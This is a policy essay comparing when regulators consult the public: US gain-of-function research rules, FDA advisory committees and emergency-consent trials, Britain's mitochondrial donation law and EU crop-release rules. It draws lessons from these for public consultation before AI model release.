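*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record kept by the department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists only four projects that HHS specialists reviewed under the framework. NIH referred two bird flu projects in 2018. Both had started before the 2014 pause and resumed with changes in 2019. NIH referred another influenza project in 2019 and funded it only without the dangerous part. The last project, referred in 2024, received no funding.

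A total as low as four does not by itself prove that NIH failed to refer projects, because research this dangerous should be rare. NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), but most work on a dangerous pathogen does not make the pathogen more dangerous.

A comparison with other rules is more revealing.

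| Rule | Type of research covered | Projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | 21 |
| 2017 framework | Reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | 4 |
| 2025 suspension | Possibly dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen | 40 |

These rules had different purposes, so differences in the numbers are to be expected. But rewording a trigger can multiply the number of projects it covers or cut it to almost none, even when the research has changed much less.

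The best-known dispute concerns US-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that the HHS group should have reviewed them but never did. NIH maintained that they fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. Both sides were arguing about a prediction, and under the framework NIH's prediction determined whether the group would review the experiments.

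The government's own advisers also found the definition too narrow. In January 2023, they warned that its emphasis on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss dangerous work (NSABB, 2023). They wanted to include moderately transmissible or moderately virulent pathogens, end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines, cover privately funded research, and make the review process more transparent.

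A group of 150 virologists, however, warned that cumbersome rules could leave humanity more vulnerable to outbreaks, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported, and one told the board that new rules might hamper efforts to track bird flu. Their concern is legitimate, because a trigger that delays urgent surveillance also harms public health.

### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the older rules and divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research on a longer list of pathogens and toxins. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which had to be reviewed by a federal department as well as the researcher's institution. The researcher still made the first judgement. *PI Self-Assessment Tool for Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, a form from COGR, an association of research institutions,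 asks scientists whether they use a listed agent and whether they reasonably anticipate certain effects. If they answer "yes", the project goes to a committee at their institution.

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

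The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of pathogens. Instead, it asks whether research on any biological agent could have one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and whether the result could seriously damage society. A surge of patients that impairs the health system would count. What happens next depends on how likely the outcome is:

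- If the research seeks the outcome, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, federal agencies cannot fund it.
- If the outcome is less certain but experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", a new independent body reviews the project.
- If experts consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the project doesn't need this review.

The policy gives no percentages. One virologist might put the chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible at 1% and conclude that it needs no special review. A second might put the chance at 10% and conclude that the experiment does need special review, and a third might put it at 40% and conclude that federal agencies cannot fund the experiment.

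The policy does more than its predecessors to check the first judgement. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and their institution must certify the application. Funding agencies then look for cases that the researchers missed. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous, but the policy sets no minimum. A researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

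Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which is serious but spreads slowly and is treatable.

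Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until both were in place.

### Why the federal reviews are closed

Residents of Cambridge could attend a hearing, and they knew who sat on the board and what it recommended. Under the 2017 framework, HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of its reviewers, or explain how they applied their criteria. It described a project publicly only after deciding to fund it, so outsiders know least about the 2024 proposal, the only one the government turned down entirely.

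Officials gave GAO several reasons for this. Staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. Publishing an unfunded proposal could expose a scientist's ideas to competitors, and reviewers might be less frank in public. The details could also help someone make a weapon. Congress recognised that concern in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which calls for more public information about such research without compromising national security.

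These reasons justify withholding some information, but not as much as HHS withheld. GAO pointed out that HHS could have described its reviewers' expertise without naming them. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, told GAO that they didn't publish information about their own risk reviews because nobody required them to. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported releasing general information.

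Secrecy also makes the record hard to check. GAO reported in 2023 that the specialists had found the 2019 influenza project acceptable with extra precautions. The department's page now describes the dangerous part as unacceptable in its proposed form. An outsider cannot tell whether these are two descriptions of the same decision.

The 2026 policy is somewhat more open. The new body must report each year on its recommendations, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls it "public-facing". Institutions must set up committees of at least five experts and are encouraged to add local residents, with non-disclosure agreements where necessary. This could let a few members of the public see sensitive evidence. But nobody has to invite the public to comment on a project, so the policy provides for expert review with some public notice, not consultation.

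The public has more opportunity to comment on general rules. NIH held listening sessions on the older policies in 2022. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH invited comments until 19 October on a draft replacement for its gene-splicing guidelines. This division of labour resembles Cambridge's, except that no citizens' panel spends four months on the question.

### How the triggers score on the four tests

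**Can someone determine it in advance?** Researchers could usually determine an experiment's containment level under the 1976 rules before starting, because it depended mostly on known ingredients. Gain-of-function rules are much harder to apply in advance because they depend on a result that isn't known yet.

The gain-of-function rule is better than the older gene-splicing guidelines at picking out research that matters to the public. It focuses on dangerous outcomes, such as a more transmissible flu virus, which could harm people anywhere. The older guidelines covered many experiments that turned out to be safe, and NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated.

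**Is it hard to avoid?** Neither rule is hard to avoid. A scientist in 1977 could avoid the Cambridge ordinance by working in another town. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except under separate rules for certain listed pathogens and toxins. A researcher can also avoid review without lying, by making an optimistic prediction about the experiment.

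Four reviews in eight years would leave plenty of time to consult the public on each one. But a low number is good only if the trigger applied to the right cases, and nobody outside the government can be confident that it did.

### Predicting an experiment and testing a model

AI developers have a large advantage over virologists, who have to predict an experiment's result because the experiment itself may create the danger. A developer can train a model, keep it on secure computers and test whether it helps with, say, biological weapons before releasing it. The trigger for public consultation before release can therefore depend on a model's test results rather than on what someone "reasonably anticipated".

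That advantage disappears if the trigger applies before training, when the developer has to forecast the model's abilities. Even after training, passing a dangerous-capability test is good evidence of danger, but failing one is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may still have the ability and a better prompt or a new tool could bring it out later. By contrast, if an attempt to make a virus more transmissible fails, the laboratory doesn't have a more transmissible virus.

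The developer would also usually make the first judgement, as researchers and NIH did. An AI regulator could borrow the audit from the 2026 policy and make it compulsory. If companies declared 40 models a year to be below the threshold, the regulator could choose ten at random, test them itself and publish how often it disagreed with the companies. This would show whether consultations were rare because few models were dangerous or because companies were not reporting them.

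Current biosecurity rules will not trigger public consultation before an AI model is released. The U.S. Government policy applies when someone plans to make a dangerous computer-designed organism, but it does not prohibit purely computational design work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House has promised only to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

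## Medicines, reviewed by trial phase and novelty

Drug regulators can wait for trial results, unlike biosecurity officials, who have to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company give a new drug to a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and allows general sale only after reviewing the results.

Experts make nearly all of these decisions. The public has a part at two points: when a drug contains an ingredient the FDA has never approved, and when researchers want to test a treatment on emergency patients who cannot consent.

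### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to begin human trials must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The trial can start after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an institutional review board (an ethics committee, usually at a hospital or university) has approved it.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Evidence needed | Who decides |
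|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | Laboratory and animal results | FDA, by not objecting, and the ethics board |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Side effects and doses from phase 1 | Company and ethics board; FDA can halt the trial |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Early signs that the drug works | Company and ethics board; FDA can halt the trial |
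| Approval | Anyone with a prescription | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | FDA |

When the trials are over, the company applies for approval. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, a 180-day review period begins, though reviews of new drugs often take longer. The agency's doctors and statisticians then check whether the data support the company's proposed use. In November 2026, the FDA rejected a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused the company of breaking the rules on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets the drug) and of changing its statistical plan after the fact.

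Even a large trial can miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 participants, but one that affects one in 50,000 has only about a 6% chance. Monitoring therefore continues after approval. The FDA explains that general sale is the first real opportunity to learn about rare and long-term effects. The agency can then order further studies, require new warnings or, in rare cases, take the drug off the market.

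Experts run most of this process, with good reason. The main risk of a drug falls on the person who takes it, and that person can usually refuse, so there is less need to consult everyone else.

### The new-ingredient rule

Section 505(s) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, applies to drugs with no previously approved "active moiety", meaning the part of the molecule that produces the effect. An already approved painkiller in a new coating does not meet this condition. The section applies to biological products, such as vaccines and cell therapies, if they have a new active ingredient.

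Under the U.S. Code, before approving one of these products, the FDA must either refer it to an advisory committee or summarise in its decision letter to the company why it did not.

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Each of the two that consider opioids has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. At a typical meeting on a new drug, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence in public, other people can speak for part of the session, and the committee votes, but the FDA makes the final decision. GAO also found that the agency had not issued guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts of interest, more than 13 years after a law required it.

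The FDA's procedure is expert review with a public hearing. People receive information and a few minutes to respond, but the FDA does not have to reply, so the procedure falls short of consultation. It is still more open than the federal reviews of dangerous virus research, where outsiders do not know who the reviewers are.

The votes appear to matter. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 drug committee meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's later action matched 88% of the votes they could compare. The agency approved 142 of 147 new drugs with a positive vote and 20 of 60 with a negative one.

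That does not prove that the advisers changed the agency's mind. They may have been good at predicting what the agency would do anyway, or the agency may have arranged the meeting to favour the answer it wanted. Many of the approvals after a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have been available.

### How explaining became normal

The FDA approved 482 new drugs between 2010 and 2021, about 40 a year, and referred only 114 of them to an advisory committee first. The share referred fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022). Writing a short explanation for not referring a drug is much easier than organising a public meeting, and the researchers Craven cites found that the agency gave only broad reasons. They recommended that it publish criteria for choosing which drugs to refer.

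The decline steepened in 2025, when the FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings on all subjects, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September, George Tidmarsh, the agency's head of drug evaluation, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). He was still open to meetings on questions affecting a whole class of drugs (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*).

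In Cambridge, it worked well to consider a whole class in public and leave individual cases to specialists. The FDA tried something similar in 2025 with two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on menopause treatment, but BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports complaints that they were one-sided. The article also cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases that year, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, though seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

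Officials had some reasonable complaints. One told reporters in March 2026 that the committees were costly and slow, and that members "do not do their homework". But the myopia drug company Sydnexis told Lawrence that it had already spent millions preparing for a meeting when the FDA cancelled the meeting. The agency then rejected the drug.

BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that no FDA advisory committee had discussed a drug application for nine months when the agency scheduled a meeting on two AstraZeneca cancer drugs for 30 April 2026. The heads of the FDA and its biologics centre then left. Their temporary successors wanted more meetings and soon scheduled at least three, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*.

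The FDA reviewed Capricor's therapy in both periods. An official planned a committee meeting on it in 2025, but Vinay Prasad, then the agency's top biologics regulator, cancelled the meeting, and the FDA rejected the therapy that July. A year later, new leaders held a meeting. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the advisers voted against the therapy. The FDA rejected it again in November. Section 505(s) had not changed, so whether outsiders heard the argument depended on who was running the agency.

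The committees can disagree with the agency's staff. *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026) reports that advisers backed Replimune's melanoma treatment by 10–3 the day after the Capricor vote, despite FDA scientists' doubts. The committees' revival may not last, because Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who had wanted more meetings, resigned with effect from 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

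### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overriding its advisers concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In March 2019, its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted they would fail. After examining more data, the company reported that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but the other showed no benefit.

On 6 November 2020, an advisory committee voted on whether the better trial, taken alone, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The committee also voted on whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of the other evidence. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

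The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. FDA officials had said at the November meeting that they were not using plaque in this way, so the advisers never voted on the argument the FDA later used to approve the drug.

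Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, also co-wrote the Daval study of committee votes. His view of the FDA is not neutral, but the votes are on the public record. In 2022, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen gave it up.

The FDA published a detailed reply to the committee's objections, which it rarely does when it overrides a negative vote. Craven reports that researchers who criticized the agency in other respects called this reply a prototype for handling such disagreements. But it came much too late for the advisers to respond to the new argument.

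### Trials on patients who cannot consent

A person bleeding to death in an ambulance cannot give informed consent to an experimental treatment, and there may be no time to find a relative. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement. The rule is section 50.24 of Title 21 of the federal regulations.

Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics board can approve such a trial only if:

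- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- researchers cannot get consent in time, or identify likely patients beforehand;
- the patients themselves stand to benefit directly;
- the trial would be impracticable without the exception.

Researchers or the board must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. They must publish the plan, risks and expected benefits before the trial, and the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. If researchers can reach a relative in time, they must give that person a chance to object.

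The rule does not set the number of people to consult, require a reply to their comments or give them a veto. The board decides whether the consultation was good enough.

A trial of PolyHeme, an oxygen-carrying blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories, tested this arrangement. Ambulances did not usually carry blood, so crews gave badly bleeding patients salt water, which replaces lost fluid but carries hardly any oxygen. From around the start of 2004 to 2006, the trial randomly assigned 714 patients at 29 US trauma centres to PolyHeme or standard care. Hospitals consulted their communities beforehand, and residents who did not want to take part could wear a bracelet saying so, though this protected only people who had heard about the trial.

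The dispute was over the hospital stage of the trial, when patients in the PolyHeme group could continue to receive it for up to 12 hours even though the hospital had donated blood, a treatment known to work. Several ethicists argued that this stage did not meet the rule's condition about unsatisfactory treatments. The consultations had not prevented the problem. Within 30 days, 13.4% of patients assigned to PolyHeme died, compared with 9.6% of the other patients, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA declined to approve the product in 2009, and the company closed.

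Researchers who study these consultations have mostly asked people whether they would accept a particular trial. Many say they would, although the share varies with the trial and how researchers ask. The answers are useful to an ethics board, but they do not show whether hospitals changed their plans in response to what people told them. The evidence is much better on how often the FDA follows its expert advisers than on whether community consultation improves a trial.

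### Where the drug triggers work and fail

Both triggers are easy to determine in advance. A chemist can tell whether an ingredient is new, and a trial plan shows whether patients will be able to consent.

The consent trigger is much better than newness at finding cases where the public has a stake, since it applies to people who will bear a risk they cannot refuse. The tenth drug of a familiar type may contain a new ingredient without raising any new question, while an old ingredient can cause great harm in a new form. Hydrocodone, an opioid, had been in use for decades when a company sought approval for a long-acting version, so the new-ingredient rule did not apply, even though addiction affects families and neighbourhoods as well as patients. The FDA chose to consult a committee and approved the product despite a negative vote.

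A company can't easily avoid the new-ingredient rule, but the FDA can avoid it by writing a paragraph. The rule on emergency trials is stricter. Researchers need the FDA's written authorisation before they begin (FDA, *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*), and the agency cannot waive the conditions (FDA, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research*, 2011). If an ethics board refuses a trial, the company must report the reasons to the FDA and to any other board considering the trial, which makes it harder for the company to find a lenient board.

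Neither trigger is likely to create an unmanageable workload. About 40 new drugs a year would require many meetings, but the FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012.

### An FDA for AI

In 2016 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", and in 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged US senators to adopt an FDA-like safety review for AI before wide deployment. The idea is attractive because a company would have to make its case before release and would expose more people to the model only as evidence accumulated. AI developers already do something similar when they give a model to selected partners first.

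It is much less clear what a developer would have to prove. A drug application names a disease, and the trials measure a result such as survival. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, and the same model can write a wedding speech and look for security flaws in a hospital's software. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, but the molecule stays the same, whereas a developer can give a model new tools a week after launch. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define.

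Early trials would also reveal less about an AI model than they do about a drug. If a company chooses its first 3,000 patients well, their results are a reasonable guide to how the next million will respond. A developer can't learn much from its first 3,000 chosen users about the few people who want to build a weapon and will try the model once it is public. A trial period without problems would therefore be only weak evidence about deliberate misuse, though it would be good evidence about ordinary faults.

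For some dangers, developers could run something close to a controlled drug trial, comparing how well untrained people plan a dangerous experiment with and without the model's help. But the FDA weighs a drug's harm against its benefit for a stated use, and no trial could measure the total benefit of a general-purpose model. Much of the release decision would therefore still be a value judgement.

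A version of the new-ingredient rule might work for AI. The law could require consultation on the first model with a dangerous ability that no released model has had, and treat later models with the same ability more like drugs with a familiar ingredient. The first downloadable version would need its own consultation. Otherwise the public would be consulted on one kind of release and get another, much as the aducanumab committee voted on one argument and the FDA relied on a different one. The law should not let the regulator skip the consultation just by giving reasons. The FDA was allowed to do that, and by 2021 it did so for almost every new drug it approved.

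The rule on emergency trials is closer to the basic argument for consulting the public on AI, since emergency patients cannot consent to a trial and bystanders cannot individually consent to a model's release. The rule also requires that the patients who bear the risk stand to benefit directly, a condition that many releases would fail. For example, a hospital patient gains little from a coding model that helps criminals shut down the hospital's computers.

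## Mitochondrial donation and modified crops, consulted on by class or by release

The FDA judges each new drug separately. Britain instead held a class consultation on mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that changes the DNA a child inherits. The government consulted the public once on the whole type of treatment, Parliament voted to allow it, and a regulator now decides which patients can have it. The European Union's rules on genetically modified crops provide for case consultation, in which people can comment on each experimental planting.

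### A ban with a power to lift it

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause incurable and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA, which contains almost all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nuclear DNA of its own. They can do this before or after fertilisation. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

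The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, banned clinics from treating patients with eggs or embryos whose DNA had been altered. But the 2008 amendments also let ministers permit techniques that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, if both Houses of Parliament approved. Parliament set both the ban and the procedure for exceptions before mitochondrial donation was ready for patients, though researchers at Newcastle University had held a licence to study it since 2005.

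*Sharpening the cutting edge* (Haimes and Taylor, 2017) reports that in 2010 the Newcastle scientists and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, asked the government to use this power. The process started because scientists wanted to offer a treatment that the law prohibited, and nobody had to measure how big an advance it was. The ban made a vote in Parliament compulsory, but not a public consultation, which the HFEA ran because ministers asked it to.

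### Four years from request to vote

Critics said the government had rushed the law on mitochondrial donation. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015) replied in *Research into Policy* with a chronology of 17 years of debate. They belonged to the Newcastle team and wanted the treatment to go ahead, but their dates are on the public record.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First scientific review | February–April 2011 | 2 months |
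| Public consultation, from ministers' request to HFEA advice | January 2012–March 2013 | 14 months |
| Government decision to proceed | March–June 2013 | 3 months |
| Drafting of the regulations | June 2013–February 2014 | 8 months |
| Consultation on the draft, and revision | February–December 2014 | 10 months |
| Parliamentary approval | December 2014–February 2015 | 10 weeks |
| From signed regulations to the first clinic licence | March 2015–March 2017 | 2 years |
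| From clinic licence to the first confirmed patient approvals | March 2017–February 2018 | 11 months |

The scientific panel reported three times before the vote and each time found no evidence that the treatment was unsafe. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, studied the ethics in the first half of 2012 and supported the treatment. The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015. Three weeks later, opponents in the House of Lords tried to block them and lost by 280 votes to 48 (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

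Even after the vote, a clinic needs a licence to offer the treatment, and the HFEA must approve each patient. It waited for a fourth scientific report, in December 2016, before accepting applications. By July 2025 it had approved 35 patients, of whom 25 had received the treatment (HFEA, 2025). Seven women had given birth to eight babies, none with signs of mitochondrial DNA disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals.

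### What the public said in 2012

The HFEA's consultation cost £220,000 and had five parts, according to Participedia, an online library of public participation projects.

| Part | People | How they came to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops in three cities | About 90 | Recruited to reflect a broad range of the public | Broad support, with conditions |
| Face-to-face survey | 979 | Representative sample | 56% positive, about 10% negative, a third undecided or unsure |
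| Two open meetings | 92 | Volunteers | Mostly positive |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 | Volunteers | Slightly more opposed than in favour |
| Patient focus group and interview | 7 | Affected by mitochondrial disease | Very positive |

The survey figures come from HuffPost UK's *Three-Parent Babies*. The workshop groups met for five hours on each of two days. A scientist taught them the biology on the first day, and on the second they debated the ethics with a bioethicist and voted three times during the discussion. They wanted counselling for parents, strict regulation, free access through the National Health Service and a fuller assessment of safety.

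The HFEA told ministers in March 2013 that there was broad support for mitochondrial donation, and recommended safeguards that reflected the workshops' conditions. The government largely accepted this advice, so the consultation probably influenced the safeguards. It is harder to show that it changed the decision to go ahead, because the scientific panel and the Nuffield Council were already favourable.

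### Was the consultation steered?

Cussins and Shanks (2013), in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting the results of its consultation. On the questionnaire's main question, 349 respondents found both versions of mitochondrial donation acceptable, 106 accepted them with caveats, and 502 found them unacceptable. Opponents were 52% of those three groups but 41% of all 1,235 people who answered the question. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails opposed it.

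The HFEA was right not to treat the questionnaire as a referendum, because campaigners on either side can fill a volunteer sample with their supporters. Many of the opponents objected to any laboratory manipulation of embryos, a view that would be less common in a representative survey. But "broad support" overstated the results of a survey in which a third of people were undecided.

Cussins and Shanks also pointed out that the survey asked general questions about science before the difficult ethical ones, which could have encouraged favourable answers. More seriously, the organisers dropped a study from later discussion groups after it had worried earlier participants, on the grounds that it was only marginally relevant. Later participants could not give an informed opinion without information so likely to change it.

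In *Decision to allow human genetic manipulation is not supported by the public*, the campaign group Human Genetics Alert complained that the consultation website followed every criticism with a rebuttal. It also said the HFEA had treated the online questionnaire as the main part of earlier consultations and played it down only when the answers were unwelcome.

The main reply came from Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, an independent assessment that the consultation's sponsors had commissioned. They judged the workshops highly successful and argued that the results differed because workshop participants could question experts and think for longer, whereas a survey produces quicker reactions. This can't be the whole explanation, since the quick reactions in the face-to-face survey were also favourable. Who chose to respond probably mattered more. Watermeyer and Rowe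 did agree that the organisers could have worded and ordered the survey questions better.

The government's 2014 consultation was easier to criticise. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Move Toward “3-Person IVF” is Risky and Premature*, it asked how to implement the draft regulations, not whether to allow the treatment. Ministers had already decided to proceed. Even so, 1,152 of the 1,857 responses opposed the techniques.

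Haimes and Taylor thought that the wider debate had neglected the alternatives. A woman with faulty mitochondria can have a healthy child with a donor's egg, though the child will not be genetically related to her. The HFEA's advice to ministers did not mention this option. Supporters' estimates of demand also varied. They often spoke of about ten families a year, but shortly before the vote the Newcastle team calculated that up to 150 births a year might benefit. The HFEA has since approved about five patients a year.

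After the vote, experiments showed that a little of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA could be carried over with the nucleus and then multiply. In 2016 the Newcastle team concluded that the treatment might reduce the risk of disease without guaranteeing prevention, and recommended combining it with prenatal screening. The HFEA had not yet licensed a clinic, so it could take these findings into account without a new law.

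### Europe's consultations on individual crop releases

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, including crops. Anyone planning a field trial needs the consent of the national authority, which normally has 90 days to decide. The authority must consult the public and give people a reasonable time to respond, which can extend the decision period by up to 30 days. When a company applies to sell a modified crop, the European Commission publishes a summary of the application and later the assessment report, and anyone can comment within 30 days. The directive does not require a reasoned reply to comments at either stage, so a country could comply with it and still fall short of full consultation.

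Comments also had limited influence because authorities had to base their decisions on risks to health and the environment. A neighbour who pointed out that a wild relative of the crop grew beside the field might get a wider buffer zone. Someone who thought the crop unnecessary, or distrusted the company selling it, could not expect the authority to refuse consent for that reason.

Opponents had more success through their governments. Several member states held up new approvals for about five years from 1999. A 2015 amendment to the directive let countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of the member states soon did so in all or part of their territory.

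Carefully involving local people did not always bring acceptance either. At Colmar in eastern France, publicly funded researchers worked with a committee that included local wine growers and environmentalists on a trial of virus-resistant vines, but activists tore up the vines in August 2010.

Britain also tried a class consultation on crops. In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, which included hundreds of local meetings and drew about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see modified crops grown in the country. Smaller groups of recruited citizens started out less hostile, but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more. The government nevertheless decided in 2004 to consider crops case by case. The mitochondrial workshops therefore don't show that informed members of the public will come round to a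 technology, or that ministers will heed their objections if they don't.

### The new rules on gene-edited plants

The directive dates from 2001, eleven years before scientists first described CRISPR, the best-known tool for making precise changes to DNA. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such tools counted as genetically modified organisms under the directive. A small edit that could have arisen naturally therefore needed the same consent and consultation as a gene from another species.

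The EU changed this with Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, which Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, describe as the end of a long and complex revision. The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories:

- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants.
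- **NGT-2** plants have more extensive or complex changes. They stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms, with a risk assessment and authorisation before sale.

Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so the older rules cover all gene-edited plants until 2028.

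NGT-1 plants will be treated like conventional plants, which need no consent for release, so they will also be exempt from the consultation that comes with consent. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), supporters expect quicker access to crops that resist pests and need fewer pesticides. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Ending consultation on each small edit is reasonable if the edit is equivalent to ordinary breeding, but people who object to gene editing itself will lose their chance to comment on each plant.

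### Consulting once or every time

Consulting once on a class of technology is much cheaper than consulting on each release. Repeating the HFEA's exercise for each of the 35 approved patients would have cost £7.7 million, and strangers would have commented on whether a particular woman should have a child. A class consultation also lets people reject a technology altogether. Under the crop directive, someone who opposes all modified crops has to object to each field separately, and each authority can rule only on the field it is considering.

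Consulting on individual cases reaches people with a particular stake and gives them something definite to discuss. A beekeeper may have no opinion about genetic modification until someone plans a trial next to the hives. For many technologies, the best approach is probably to combine the one Cambridge chose for gene splicing, in which the public debates the class and experts review each case, with further consultation when a case affects particular people.

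The main weakness of a class consultation is that it can go out of date. British law reduces this risk by defining the class narrowly. It permits mitochondrial donation only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, so clinics could not use it to treat infertility unless the law changed. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 科学网 reported a *Nature* investigation into clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that offer the technique to women without faulty mitochondria, mainly to improve older women's chances of pregnancy. The largest human study it mentions had 30 participants, no control group and one successful birth. A narrow permission prevents this kind of expansion only in the country that adopts it.

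Both triggers are easy to check in advance. A clinic knows whether it plans to replace an egg's mitochondria, and a breeder knows which techniques it used to produce a plant, although a court had to settle whether gene editing counted as genetic modification.

The British ban more accurately targets changes in which the public has a stake, because it covers alterations that future generations inherit. The crop directive is less precise because it can require consultation on a harmless modified plant while exempting a herbicide-tolerant plant bred with older methods, even if farmers would spray both with the same chemicals.

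People can avoid either trigger. The first known birth after mitochondrial donation for a faulty gene was in 2016. A US-based team had carried out the treatment in Mexico, where its leader said there were "no rules". From 2028, plant breeders will have a reason to keep their edits just inside the NGT-1 limits. The British ban does far better at keeping consultations rare, since it led to one decision on a whole class, while the crop directive calls for a new consultation with almost every trial.

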